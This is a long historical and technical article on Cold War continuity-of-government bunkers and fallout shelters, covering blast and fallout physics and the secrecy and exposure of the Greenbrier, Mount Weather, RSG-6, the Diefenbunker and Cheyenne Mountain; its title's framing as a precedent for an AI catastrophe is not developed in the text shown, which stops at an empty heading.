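# Cold War government bunkers and civil defense as precedents for surviving an AI catastrophe

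## What Cold War shelters had to survive

During the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union, Switzerland and other countries built shelters against nuclear attack. Some were bunkers for a government or military command, and others were for millions of ordinary people. These shelters are the nearest precedent for one in which people might outlast a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. How well the precedent applies depends on what the builders expected to happen above ground. They expected nuclear explosions, perhaps thousands of them, followed by radiation that would weaken with time.

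### Governments and populations

Continuity of government means the plans, places and legal arrangements that keep a national government working after an attack kills or scatters its leaders. Civil defense means protecting the population and the economy through shelters, evacuation, warning and training. American officials ran the two side by side for decades without fully combining them. In April 1952 President Truman ordered every federal department to plan how its staff and supplies would help in a civil defense emergency and how it would keep its own essential functions going. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *New Civil Defense Program* (1961), the order set no priority between the two duties, and the departments took them lightly and never drew up full plans.

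The two aims also differ in how far anyone can plan for them. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, judged the economic and social aftermath too unclear for detailed recovery plans, but saw no such obstacle to planning for the survival of a government. The engineering also differs, because a bunker for a few hundred leaders can be deep and expensive but is itself a target, while a shelter place for a citizen has to be cheap and, in much of the country, would be many miles from the nearest bomb.

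### Blast, ground shock and hardness

A nuclear explosion sends out a wave of compressed air. Overpressure is the amount by which the pressure in that wave exceeds normal air pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). The Office of Technology Assessment gave these figures for a one-megaton weapon, equal to a million tons of TNT, exploding 8,000 feet up:

| Distance from the point below the burst | Peak overpressure | Peak wind | Typical effect |
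|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 miles | 20 psi | 470 mph | Reinforced concrete buildings collapse |
| 3.0 miles | 10 psi | 290 mph | Most factories and commercial buildings collapse |
| 4.4 miles | 5 psi | 160 mph | Typical houses collapse |
| 5.9 miles | 3 psi | 95 mph | Steel-frame buildings lose their walls |
| 11.6 miles | 1 psi | 35 mph | Flying glass and debris endanger people |

Because blast pressure acts on whole surfaces, even 5 psi puts more than 180 tons of force on the wall of a two-story house. The human body can withstand the direct effect of about 30 psi. Most blast deaths happen because a building falls on someone or the wind throws them into an object, so a strong roof and walls help a great deal.

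Hardness is the overpressure or ground shock that a structure can take and still work. *The Effects of Nuclear War* sets the threshold for a blast shelter at about 10 psi of overpressure and treats 40 to 50 psi as reasonably attainable. An attacker who chooses the burst height to spread 5 to 10 psi over the widest area exposes little or no ground to more than 40 or 50 psi. To break the harder shelters, the attacker has to burst the weapon lower, which wrecks fewer buildings and factories.

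Even the best blast shelter fails if it is targeted and hit directly, and sufficiently accurate missiles can destroy even missile silos.

An underground shelter avoids the blast wind but is exposed to ground shock. An explosion at or near the surface sends a wave through soil and rock, and the air blast also pushes down on the ground as it passes. Even if a tunnel holds, the shock can break its pipes and throw people and machinery against the walls. No tunnel holds close to the explosion, where a one-megaton surface burst digs a crater about 1,000 feet across and 200 feet deep. The explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and power lines well beyond the reach of the blast.

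### From hours of warning to minutes

Strategic warning is evidence, days or weeks ahead, that an attack is becoming likely, such as a worsening crisis or unusual military movements. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is already under way. Leaders who trust a strategic warning can evacuate their cities, but after a tactical warning people can do only what the weapon's remaining travel time allows.

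A bomber attack would have allowed hours of warning. In the early 1950s, according to the military historian Waters in *Space Heritage*, the US Air Force needed three to six hours' notice to disperse its own bombers, launch interceptors and start civil defense measures. In 1952 a study group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommended a chain of radars in the far north, the Distant Early Warning Line. A bomber crossing the line's eastern end was still about two hours from Maine and nearly four from Nebraska. American evacuation plans relied on people leaving the cities between the radar alert and the bombers' arrival.

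An intercontinental ballistic missile reaches its target in about half an hour, and ground radar can detect it only after it rises above the horizon. In the late 1950s, Time magazine quoted General Earle Partridge, who commanded North American air defense: "I have no radar to detect missiles and no defense against them." New radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), then provided about fifteen minutes of warning. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS* describes how computers would calculate each missile's path and predict its point of impact to within a 300-mile radius, at least fifteen minutes before it landed. The history suggests that much could be done in that time, such as getting interceptors and bombers into the air and scattering them. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the radars also began to give the United States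 the ability to fire its missiles before incoming ones could destroy them.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, an outdoor warning could reach almost half the American population within fifteen minutes of a national alert. Some of those people would have heard the siren at about the time the missile arrived. Planners turned instead to moving city residents into the countryside during a crisis, which required several days of strategic warning. Without that much warning, anyone, including the president, could use a shelter only if it was a few minutes away.

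### Fallout and the two-week stay

When a fireball touches the ground, it draws up earth, makes it radioactive and lifts it into the cloud. Some particles fall near the explosion within minutes, and much of the rest comes down as dust in a long plume downwind. An explosion high enough to keep the fireball off the ground produces very little of this early fallout. But an attacker has reason to use surface bursts against missile silos, because they give the best chance of destroying them. People beyond the reach of the blast would have from 30 minutes to more than a day before the fallout arrived, according to *The Effects of Nuclear War*.

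Fallout harms people mainly through gamma rays, and the doses add up. Roentgens measure the radiation and rems measure the biological damage, but for gamma rays the two are roughly equal. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a dose of 450 rem within about a week causes fatal illness in half the people exposed, and 600 rem does so in nine out of ten. A dose of 50 to 200 rem causes nausea and lowers resistance to disease. People exposed to less than 50 rem notice nothing at the time, though some later develop cancer.

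Mass stops gamma rays. *Human Radiation Injury* reports that a basement cuts exposure to a tenth, and the equivalent of three feet of earth cuts it to one five-thousandth. Heaping earth against a basement's walls and windows cuts exposure inside to about a twentieth.

A fallout shelter only shields people from radiation, while a blast shelter resists overpressure. In May 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that civil defense could not assure blast protection, and he proposed fallout shelters alone. The House Committee on Government Operations replied that the distinction was easy to exaggerate, since an adequate fallout shelter gives some protection from blast and any blast shelter gives protection from fallout. But people may have to stay in a fallout shelter for two weeks, so it also needs supplies and ventilation that a blast shelter may lack. *The Effects of Nuclear War* gives the example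 of a subway station, which is a good blast shelter but a poor fallout shelter unless it has special provision for water and ventilation.

The two weeks come from the way fallout decays. It is a mixture of many radioactive substances. The short-lived ones give off intense radiation and are soon gone, which leaves the slower ones. So the total does not halve at regular intervals, as the radiation from a single substance does. It falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, roughly according to the formula

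R(t) = R1 × t^(−1.2)

where R1 is the dose rate one hour after the explosion and t is the time since the explosion in hours. Since 7^1.2 is about 10, each sevenfold increase in time cuts the rate about tenfold. Adding up the rate from hour a to hour b gives the total dose over that period:

D = 5 × R1 × (a^(−0.2) − b^(−0.2))

SCOPE's *Radiological Dose Assessments*, the work of an international scientific committee on the environment, illustrates the rule with a rate of 1,000 per hour at one hour. In roentgens, and for someone standing in the open from the first hour on, the two formulas give:

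| Time after the explosion | Dose rate per hour | Total dose so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 0 |
| 7 hours | 97 | 1,600 |
| 49 hours | 9.4 | 2,700 |
| 14 days (336 hours) | 0.93 | 3,440 |

Seven hours outdoors would give anyone several times a lethal dose. About two-thirds of the two-week dose arrives in the first day, so getting under cover early matters more than staying there to the end. In a plain basement, where the dose rate is a tenth of that outdoors, people would still receive about 340 roentgens over the two weeks, enough to kill some of them. The earthed-up basement would reduce that to about 170 roentgens, and three feet of earth would reduce it to less than one.

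After 14 days, an hour outside would expose a person to about 0.9 roentgens. RadResponder's *Perimeter & Zones*, current guidance for American emergency crews, sets the edge of the dangerous zone at 10 roentgens per hour, and even there responders could likely work for several hours without acute effects. So a person could go out to fetch water or look for a neighbor. But someone living outside would receive about 21 roentgens in the first full day, about 120 in the first week and about 320 in the first month. Spending part of each day indoors, as people ordinarily do, would cut exposure to perhaps a third, which is still more than 100 roentgens over the month.

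The Office of Technology Assessment described much the same course. People would stay in shelters almost all the time for the first 10 to 30 days. The shelter period would end once they could do a day's work outside, but they would have to wait weeks longer before living in poorly shielded houses. Within two or three months they would ignore the remaining radiation.

Two weeks is therefore a convention, and the time people need to stay sheltered depends on the local fallout. Where the fallout is ten times as heavy, the wait for the same dose rate is about seven times as long, or nearly 14 weeks. The worked example is already severe, with about 3,200 roentgens in the first week. That is slightly more than the 3,000 that marks the innermost contour on the Office of Technology Assessment's map of fallout from a one-megaton surface burst in Detroit. The outermost contour marks 90 roentgens, and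 people there could come out far sooner.

The formula also applies only to fallout that has already landed. The radiation rate at a given place rises before it falls, and rain can concentrate the particles in hot spots that no formula predicts. SCOPE describes the rule as approximate, on the cautious side, and good for the first six months. After that, radiation generally fades faster than the formula predicts, although strontium-90 and cesium-137 last for years. The outer parts of the Detroit plume would take two to three years to become safe by peacetime standards, and areas further in would take about ten. If a weapon destroyed a nuclear power reactor, the debris would decay more slowly than ordinary fallout, and people who could not leave the area would need shelter for months.

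### One attack, then recovery

Planners therefore expected a single attack, after which survivors would go into shelters. In the best shelters they would button up, which meant sealing the doors and running on the shelter's own air, water, power and food. The danger outside would weaken on its own. After about two weeks people would make short trips outside, later they would work full days, and then they would start to rebuild. The Office of Technology Assessment's account of an all-out attack on the United States follows this order, from the first hours through a shelter period of up to a month to what it called recuperation.

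Because fallout decays at a known rate, a builder can estimate, within limits, how long people will have to stay inside and therefore how much food, water and air-system capacity they will need. The air system is easy to underrate. *The Effects of Nuclear War* warns that rising heat, humidity and carbon dioxide could themselves kill people in a crowded, airtight room, and that rubble heated by a firestorm can stay intolerably hot for days after the fire is out.

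Recovery at the end of the sequence is much less certain. The Office of Technology Assessment thought even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy if circumstances were favorable. But with about 250 cities in ruins, few outsiders would be able to send help, and they would probably wait until they believed the attack was over and the fallout had reached safe levels.

The analysts acknowledged that they assumed in all their cases that the war would end after one attack, which simplified the calculations. They asked how much worse things would be if a few more weapons then destroyed the new centers of population and government. Any of those weapons that burst at ground level would also restart the fallout curve from the first hour, for people who had already eaten two weeks of their supplies.

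## The Greenbrier and other secret shelters: how they were hidden and exposed

A shelter too weak to survive a direct hit can still protect the people inside if the attacker never aims at it. The United States government relied on this when it built a shelter for Congress under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in White Sulphur Springs, West Virginia, about 250 miles from Washington. Most Americans first heard of it in May 1992, more than thirty years after digging began. Shelters in Virginia, England and Canada became public sooner, each in a different way.

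### A capitol under a hotel

In January 1955, President Eisenhower and congressional leaders discussed a wartime meeting place for Congress. American Heritage's *Mr. Smith Goes Underground* quotes handwritten notes of the meeting, in which Eisenhower complained that he had pressed the matter a year earlier and heard that Congress was not interested. When a congressman raised martial law, Eisenhower would allow for perhaps a week of it. In 1956 the leaders of both chambers wrote to Walter Tuohy, president of the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway, which owned the Greenbrier. According to The Vindicator's *Bunker spills secrets to public*, the two-sentence letter asked for help on matters vital to Congress. The government had already used the hotel during the Second World War, first to hold interned enemy diplomats and then as an Army hospital.

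Published accounts put the start of construction between 1957 and 1959 and its end in 1961 or 1962. Robert Conte, the hotel's longtime historian, writes in e-WV, West Virginia's online encyclopedia, that construction ended in mid-1962. The National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Greenbrier Bunker* (2018) gives the completion date as October 16, 1962, just before the public learned of the Cuban missile crisis.

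The Greenbrier bunker cost $14 million to build, according to *Congress Has Cold-War Era Hidden Bunker*, the Los Angeles Times' 1992 report on its disclosure. That is roughly $12,700 for each of its about 1,100 beds. Officials gave no figure for three decades of upkeep, but the Washington Times reported that the government paid the hotel's owners $50,000 to $60,000 a year in rent.

The Greenbrier bunker had 112,544 square feet on two floors. Paul Fritz Bugas, who ran the site from 1970 until it closed, described the layout in PBS's *Interview with Paul Fritz Bugas*. New arrivals would have showered, given up their clothes and gone to one of 18 dormitories, each with 60 beds. There was a cafeteria for 400, an operating room, an intensive care unit and a communications center that could reach the other relocation sites. The House would have met in an auditorium with about 440 seats and the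 Senate in one with about 130. A larger room beside them, the Exhibit Hall, could hold joint sessions. Members could have addressed the surviving public from a television studio, in front of a picture of the Capitol. The waste incinerator could double as a crematorium. Each bed was assigned to a particular person, and a staff member retyped the list after each election.

The Mosler Safe Company of Ohio made the blast doors. Bedigan's *Inside the bunker that was a secret for five decades* describes the largest as 15 feet high, just over 12 feet wide, 19.5 inches thick and more than 28 tons in weight. A push of 50 pounds could move it. According to Dissent's *The Graceland of Cold War Tourism*, the doors could be opened and closed only from the inside.

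Once the doors closed, these supplies would have set the length of the stay:

| Supply | Stock | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Air, with the vents shut | The air already inside | 72 hours |
| Diesel fuel | 42,000 gallons | 40 to 45 days |
| Food | Enough for about 1,000 people | 60 days in most accounts |
| Water in the tanks | 75,000 gallons | 40 days at 1.7 gallons per person per day |

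After three days the ventilation system would have drawn in outside air through filters for radioactive, chemical and biological agents. The hotel's own brochure, cited in Vita Brevis' *A Secret Government Hideaway in the Allegheny Mountains* (2022), gives 40 days of supplies, while NPR's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* gives six months of food. The difference matters little, because without outside electricity the generators would have stopped after about six weeks, shutting off the ventilation, cooling and lights. Six weeks is still three times the two-week stay that planners usually assumed for fallout. The water supply was more limited than the figure suggests, since the tanks normally refilled from a source three-quarters of a mile away and the decontamination showers would also have drawn on them.

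Sources disagree more seriously about the bunker's depth. The museum's page and Smithsonian magazine's *The Town That Kept Its Nuclear Bunker a Secret for Three Decades* put it 720 feet underground, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Casper* gives 20 feet. The larger number is almost certainly a horizontal distance that some later writers mistook for a vertical one. West Virginia Tourism's *Have you been to the secret bunker at the Greenbrier?* and the brochure both describe the bunker as reaching 720 feet "into the hillside", and the western entrance tunnel alone is about 430 feet long. Bugas said that between 25 and almost 100 feet of earth lay on top of that tunnel's concrete. The Los Angeles Times' *Cold War relic a tourist draw* puts the bunker 64 feet beneath the hotel. The actual cover was therefore tens of feet thick and varied with the slope of the hill.

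A one-megaton surface burst would have left a crater deeper than the bunker, so a direct hit would have destroyed it. The museum estimates that the bunker could have withstood a blast 15 to 30 miles away. At 15 miles, though, a one-megaton air burst produces less than 1 psi of overpressure, which ordinary houses survive with damage. Despite its heavy doors, the Greenbrier was essentially a fallout shelter, even though an enemy would have had strong reason to target the people it was built to protect.

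### A cover that was partly true

The railway announced that it was adding a wing to the hotel, with guest rooms, a medical clinic and an exhibition hall. It built the wing and put the bunker underneath at the same time, so anyone who asked about the trucks and the excavation got a true but incomplete answer. Bugas recalled that the managers even openly marked the Exhibit Hall as a fallout shelter, which helped explain the concrete.

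The Exhibit Hall and the two auditoriums then opened for business. For thirty years trade associations met in these rooms, which were part of the bunker. Wallpaper and a decorator's screen hid the blast door beside them. If a guest noticed the hinges, the staff could explain them as an "expansion joint". High-voltage warning signs at the western entrance and on the bunker's air-intake hut discouraged people from approaching. Deliveries usually came in the middle of the night, and the generators ran then too because people were less likely to notice the smoke.

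Twelve to 15 government employees maintained all this under the name Forsythe Associates. The company supposedly had its head office in Arlington, Virginia, and a contract to look after the hotel's televisions and audiovisual equipment. Its staff did do that work, which Bugas estimated took 15 or 20 percent of their time. The hotel had about 1,000 televisions, so there was always something to repair. The staff lived in different towns around the valley and dressed like other hotel workers. According to The Vindicator, hotel employees still missed them years later because they had also repaired televisions in people's homes.

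About 70 hotel employees also worked in the bunker on a need-to-know basis, according to The Daily Herald's *Cold War bunker under West Virginia resort reopens to tourists*. Some kept the secret from their families. Schnabel's *Open for Business* (1996) describes Tom Dotson, a doctor at the hotel clinic who took part in bunker drills and would have stayed inside with Congress. He told his family only that he might never come home if there was a war. His daughter learned the reason from a television program after the site closed.

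Secrecy also made the bunker harder to test. In winter, when the hotel might have as few as a hundred guests, up to 50 hotel employees and perhaps a hundred outside specialists sealed themselves in to try out the equipment. American Heritage reports that they stayed for only 12 to 16 hours because a longer exercise would have disrupted the hotel and aroused suspicion. The drills were therefore much shorter than the 72 hours the stored air would last or the 40 days the fuel would last. Only the congressional leadership received briefings, so nearly all the people with assigned beds were unaware that the beds existed.

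### What the neighbors worked out

The construction workers could tell what the project was for. They poured about 50,000 tons of concrete, and one of them, Randy Wickline, later said that "a fool would have known." Truman Wright, who managed the hotel, remembered that a contractor who had just installed 110 urinals asked what anyone could exhibit there.

Other people drew conclusions from what they could see. Smithsonian magazine describes guards and huge steel doors arriving by truck, and reports that many residents understood within weeks that the new wing was more than a hotel extension. When Conte arrived in 1978, he wondered why a three-story building had taken three years to finish. Local people asked him why a town of 3,000 had a 7,000-foot runway. Margaret Clay Hambrick, who heard the rumors at school, realized that a bomb aimed at the bunker would kill everyone who lived nearby.

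Residents rarely discussed the bunker with outsiders. The Greenbrier was by far the largest employer in the county, and several generations of the same family might work there. Residents also feared a Soviet attack, and some had security clearances. The father of one resident, Ann Tate Bell, ran the local airport. When his young son described riding an elevator at the construction site, he gathered the boy's friends and told them never to mention it again.

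Most neighbors wrongly thought the shelter was for the president, which let Wright deny the rumor without lying. Conte calls this "a secret within a secret". But an attacker would have needed only the location, and by the early 1960s much of Greenbrier County had a good idea of that. The published accounts contain no evidence on whether Soviet intelligence ever picked up the rumor. Thirty years without a newspaper story is therefore weak evidence that the shelter was hidden from the Soviet Union.

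### How the story came out

Ted Gup, an investigative reporter, had already written about the government's emergency sites, including Mount Weather in Virginia, when an anonymous source told him about the Greenbrier. Conte understands that the source worked for the federal government and objected to spending money on a nuclear bunker after the Cold War. Gup told American Heritage that his main sources came from within "the Doomsday establishment" and saw the bunker as an anachronism that kept itself going. They thought the people who ran it feared the press more than discovery by the Soviet Union.

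Gup checked into the hotel in February 1992. According to Ted Kleisner, then the Greenbrier's president, Gup booked on the pretext of writing a travel article and asked for a room in the West Virginia Wing, which guests never requested. Deseret News reports that the hotel looked into his background before he arrived. Gup, however, says he walked into Kleisner's office and announced that he was writing about a secret government installation under the hotel. Kleisner gave his word that there was no such thing and warned Gup that nobody would ever believe him again if he published.

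The hotel kept track of Gup's outgoing telephone calls while he looked around. He saw a high-speed shredder in the supposed television repair shop and shelves of books on nuclear war in Bugas's office. *Touring the secret Cold War bunker that Congress never used* (Smerconish, 2018) recounts how Gup pointed out five large steel hinges protruding from a wall. Kleisner laughed and used the line about the expansion joint. Gup also found John Londis, a retired Army cryptography expert who had been Forsythe's first manager at the hotel. Londis, by then 76, insisted he had only provided television service.

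Bugas and Kleisner concluded that denial had failed. Gup had told Kleisner that he had dropped stories before for national security reasons, so the two men wanted to show him the bunker and persuade him it was worth protecting. A Defense Department investigator refused to allow it. Both men continued to believe they could have changed Gup's mind, but Gup says nothing they might have revealed would have made him drop the story.

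The Washington Post held the article for much of the spring while officials appealed to the paper. House Speaker Thomas Foley and other congressional leaders met its editors several times, and Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, spoke to Katharine Graham, who headed the company. Kleisner suggested that the congressional leaders disclose the bunker themselves, say that the country no longer needed it, and give medals to the people who had run it. An aide to Foley rejected the idea, certain that the article would attract little notice.

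The Washington Times learned of the story and published a shorter version first, on Friday, May 29, 1992. The congressional leaders confirmed the bunker's existence that day. Gup's article appeared in the Post's Sunday magazine on May 31, and within a day Foley had written to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney to recommend that the government stop supporting the site.

Some accounts date the closure to 1992 and others to 1995, and both dates have a basis. The Savvy Traveler's *Going Underground in America* (2000) reports that the bunker lost its wartime role almost at once but took nearly three years to clear out. The Defense Department formally gave up its lease on July 31, 1995, according to a letter by an assistant secretary of defense that the Associated Press reported in Roanoke Times' *Pentagon Gives Back Posh Digs* (1995). Much of the space was later used for commercial data storage. Smerconish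 wondered whether this was a new cover story, and Gup told him that it could be, though he doubted it.

### Whether the Post should have published

The congressional leaders argued that publication had destroyed the secrecy that was the bunker's main protection. In their joint statement, they said the program's "key vulnerability" was its dependence on a fixed site that could not survive a direct hit. Once the location was public, an enemy could target it. Bugas thought the article had done a disservice to the country's security.

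This argument is sound within limits, but it was not the leaders' only concern. According to editors at both newspapers, Foley also worried that news of an expensive secret shelter would reflect badly on the House, which was already facing several scandals. The House majority leader, Richard Gephardt, signed the joint statement criticizing the article, but on the same day he issued his own statement calling the bunker "a relic of the Cold War which probably ought to be mothballed", Deseret News reports.

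Leonard Downie, the Post's executive editor, said he published the story because he considered it historically significant and did not think it put lives or national security in great danger, since the bunker's usefulness was already in doubt. The plan assumed Washington would have a long warning. Wesley Pruden, the managing editor of the Washington Times, said it had never occurred to him that anyone could treat the matter as a national security issue with the Cold War over.

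Downie's point about warning time is the strongest, and it applied well before 1992. The Greenbrier was an hour from Washington by air or about five hours by road, and Bugas's staff needed four to eight hours to make the bunker ready. A bomber attack might have left that much time, but radar would have given only fifteen minutes' warning of a missile. So from about the time the bunker opened, Congress could not have reached it in time in a surprise missile attack, and it could work only if Congress left Washington during a crisis, before any attack began.

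Bugas believed that it would have. He expected a war to follow days or weeks of rising tension, and detailed plans existed to move the members during that period. Gup replied that this was the worst flaw, because if Congress suddenly left the capital, the Soviet Union might conclude that the United States was about to attack and strike first. He thinks this is why the members stayed in Washington during the Cuban missile crisis. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 2006, without giving a source, that the government had come within 12 hours of sending them to the Greenbrier. That claim does not settle whether an evacuation would have been safe.

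It is also unclear how many members would have agreed to go. Tip O'Neill, the Speaker from 1977 to 1987, said that he "kind of lost interest" when he learned that his wife could not come. Bugas maintained that later plans provided for families, with room for 1,400 dependents in a pressurized area next to the bunker. If so, O'Neill was either briefed before those plans were made or not told about them.

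Publication in 1962 would have done more harm, because the Soviet Union was an active enemy and exposure would have deprived Congress of its only purpose-built shelter when it was new. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, the Greenbrier had for three decades taken too long to reach in a surprise attack, and people inside the program were calling it obsolete, so secrecy protected little when the article appeared. The leaders had also passed up the chance to announce the bunker on their own terms.

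### Mount Weather, RSG-6 and the Diefenbunker

A plane crash drew attention to Mount Weather, the underground site in Virginia's Blue Ridge that was to shelter the president, the cabinet and the Supreme Court. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport and flew into the mountain. All 92 people aboard died, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*.

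The aircraft came down about a mile and a half from the bunker. *In a Place that Doesn't Exist*, an account by the aviation history website Check-Six, describes what followed. Sheriff's officers sealed the crash site and told reporters that federal security agents from Mount Weather had ordered it. The crash had cut power and telephone lines in the area, and teletype machines in 25 news and telephone offices around the country began to print garbled text. When reporters asked what the facility was for, how many people worked there and how long it had been in use, a spokesman politely declined to answer, which made them more curious. Julius Becton, who later headed the federal emergency agency, said rescue crews had also noticed cars parked near the mountaintop with nothing nearby to explain them.

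The bunker had gone 16 years without this kind of attention since the government finished it in 1958. Official silence lasted much longer. In May 1992 the Los Angeles Times wrote that the exact location of the president's bunker in the Virginia mountains was still undisclosed, though in a list beside the article it named Mount Weather and described who would go there. Unlike the Greenbrier, Mount Weather stayed in service after its exposure. It was inside a mountain, so it still had some protection without secrecy.

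In Britain, anti-nuclear activists deliberately exposed a secret government bunker in 1963. Officials would have used the bunker, Regional Seat of Government 6 (RSG-6) at Warren Row, near Reading, to run part of southern England after a nuclear attack. Early that year a handful of activists calling themselves the Spies for Peace got inside, took photographs and copied documents. In April they posted several thousand copies of a pamphlet, *Danger! Official Secret RSG-6*, to newspapers, politicians and other campaigners. The pamphlet gave the bunker's location, named officials who would work there and argued that the government was preparing to save itself while the population died. The group timed it for the annual Easter march from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Aldermaston to London, and hundreds of marchers left the route to protest outside the bunker. The police never caught the group.

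Gup and the Spies for Peace both published against the government's wishes, but for different reasons. Gup presented the Greenbrier as an outdated plan and later called it well-intentioned. The Spies for Peace objected to the whole idea of government from a bunker, and they published only months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the plans were current. The case for secrecy and the case for telling voters were both stronger in 1963 than in 1992, because the government might actually have used the plans.

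A newspaper exposed Canada's main government bunker before it opened. The army began building it in 1959 at Carp, outside Ottawa, and called it a signals establishment. George Brinnell, a reporter for the Toronto Telegram, took an interest in the site, and in 1961 the paper published an aerial photograph of it, with a headline about the 78 bathrooms planned for the supposed signals station. The headline also called the bunker the Diefenbunker, after Prime Minister John Diefenbaker, and the name stuck. The government finished the bunker anyway and kept it in service until 1994. The Diefenbunker was designed to survive a near miss, so, like Mount Weather, it did not depend on secrecy alone.

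| Shelter | Work began | Exposed | Kept from the wider public for | What led to the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbrier | About 1958 | May 1992 | About 34 years | An insider's tip to a reporter |
| Mount Weather bunker | 1954 | December 1974 | About 20 years | An airliner crash |
| RSG-6 | About 1960 | April 1963 | A few years | Activists who broke in |
| Diefenbunker | 1959 | 1961 | About 2 years | Bathroom fittings at the building site |

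### Where the leaks came from

All secret shelters risked exposure during construction, because the builders had to bring in large objects and many workers. The plumbing was especially hard to explain. A blast door could pass for industrial equipment and extra concrete for an engineer's caution, but toilets indicate how many people a building is meant to hold. A reporter exposed the shelter at Carp after noticing its toilets. A contractor at the Greenbrier also noticed the toilets there, but only joked about them to the manager and went back to work.

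Workers and neighbors could know about a shelter for decades without exposing it. In Greenbrier County, they had jobs to protect and were proud of their part in the country's defense, and many were furious with Gup for exposing the bunker in 1992. The shelter at Carp was half an hour from Ottawa and its many journalists, and its neighbors had no comparable employer to protect. A government hiding a shelter would have done better to choose a place where people had reasons to keep quiet than a place where nobody would notice.

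Far fewer people had access to a shelter once it was operating, but any one of them could expose it. The Greenbrier's cover held, despite suspicion throughout the valley, until someone in the government decided that the program was a waste of money. Security clearances and pledges of silence worked as long as the people who signed them believed in what they were protecting. The Spies for Peace had never believed in the secret shelters and risked prison to expose them. The crash exposed Mount Weather by accident, though any visitor could already have noticed the guards, the parked cars and the refusal to answer questions.

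Four cases are too few to establish how long a secret shelter usually stays secret. These four are also known only because their secrecy failed, so the comparison leaves out any shelter that nobody has exposed. Congress may well have one. NPR reported in 2011 that the lawmakers' wartime shelter had moved and that Bill Arkin, a Washington Post reporter, was among the few people who knew the new location, which he would not disclose.

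## Cheyenne Mountain: blast protection, missile accuracy and electromagnetic pulse

The United States never tried to hide Cheyenne Mountain, its best-known bunker. The site, on the edge of Colorado Springs, held the command post of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian organization that watched for Soviet bombers and missiles. According to Patton (1999), in *Going Ballistic!*, tourists had been coming since the early 1960s, and by the late 1990s about 20,000 came each year. Because its location was public, the bunker had to rely on rock and engineering for protection.

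### Building inside granite

In the 1950s the air defense headquarters was above ground at Ent Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. Its commander, General Earle Partridge, thought the building was too small and too easy to attack or sabotage, and in January 1956 he told his staff to plan an underground center. According to Laslie's *The storied history of Cheyenne Mountain* (2020), in 1958 he asked for a site away from other prime targets that could keep working after a thermonuclear explosion. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, pointed to a granite mountain near Colorado Springs.

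Digging began with a ceremonial explosion on June 16, 1961. CSPM's *NORAD*, written for a museum by the Space Force historian Rick Sturdevant, describes a new technique called smooth-wall blasting. Miners set off charges in a precisely timed series so that the remaining rock cracked less. The excavation took 367 days, according to Chavana's *Airmen operate America's fortress*. Workers then drove about 110,000 bolts, some of them 32 feet long, into the walls and ceilings to hold the rock together.

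The granite was less solid than the planners had hoped. Engineers found cracks running parallel to the planned corridors and had to rotate the layout by 70 degrees. Where two corridors crossed, the ceiling was so weak that they built a concrete dome under it, between 4 and 14 feet thick, for about $2.7 million. The repair delayed the rest of the work, and the buildings inside were not ready until January 1965. That spring, meltwater flooded the access tunnel, and crews brought in some of the electronic equipment by rowboat.

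In late 1963 the Pentagon's research director complained that NORAD was planning too many computers with overlapping functions, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a study. NORAD's declassified history for the second half of 1964 gives April 1, 1966 as the target date for the new center to match the capabilities of the old one at Ent. NORAD moved its operations into the mountain on April 20, 19 days late, although U.S. Space Force's *Cheyenne Mountain Space Force Station* dates full operation to February 1967.

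In 1961 officials estimated the cost at $66 million, including equipment. Behar (2012), in *The Secret World of NORAD*, gives a final figure of $142 million, about ten times what the Greenbrier bunker cost. The center opened ten years after Partridge's order, and missiles had replaced bombers as the main danger since he began planning.

### How the blast passes the doors

A tunnel nine-tenths of a mile long runs through the mountain from a north entrance to a south one. The doors to the command post are in the tunnel's side wall, about a third of a mile from the north entrance, so a blast wave entering at one end would run past them and most of its force would leave at the other end. A shock wave that hits a wall head-on rebounds, which raises the pressure on the wall to at least twice that of the wave itself, and to about eight times for the strongest shocks. A door parallel to the wave's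 path avoids most of this extra load.

The main doors are three feet thick and weigh 25 tons each. Sturdevant counts three of them, while Chavana counts two and a smaller 17-ton door. According to Roughton's *Beyond the Blast Doors*, they can seal the mountain in 40 seconds. If the power fails, the crew can close them with a hand crank. Forty seconds is too slow to react to an explosion, so the crew would have to shut the doors when warned of an attack.

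Air, water, fuel and sewage also have to cross the barrier, and an open pipe would let the blast pressure in. Workers installed 58 blast valves, each weighing 8,500 pounds. C&E Museum's *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous* explains that sensors at both tunnel entrances detect the rise in pressure and trigger the valves to close, so the air supply can stay open until then.

The chambers behind the doors cover about four and a half acres and lie under 2,000 feet of granite. They contain fifteen steel buildings, most of them three stories high, none of which touches the rock. The buildings stand on 1,319 steel springs weighing about 1,000 pounds each. (Sturdevant gives 937 heavier springs, but several official descriptions give more than 1,300.) If a ground shock jolted the chamber floor, the springs would compress and pass the movement to the buildings more slowly and gently. The buildings can move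 12 inches in any direction, and Roughton puts the gap between them and the rock at 18 inches. Flexible passages connect the buildings.

Colorado Springs normally supplies the electricity, with six diesel generators of about 1,750 kilowatts each as backup. Patton was told that 800 people could live inside for a month. Accounts of the water supply vary widely. Patton gives 4.5 million gallons, while History of Information's *The Origins of NORAD*, which reproduces a 2012 Wikipedia article, describes four reservoirs that could hold 1.5 million gallons but kept between 30,000 and 120,000. Three of the reservoirs were for industrial use and one was for drinking. Over 30 days, 30,000 gallons would give each of 800 people 1.25 gallons a day and 120,000 would give them 5, so even the lowest figure supports a month's stay.

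A fire is also harder to escape in a sealed mountain than in an ordinary building. A firefighter told Roughton that when an alarm sounds, people inside cannot simply walk out. They depend on the fire crew to tell them which route is clear of smoke, and the way out is a half-mile tunnel.

### How strong the mountain was

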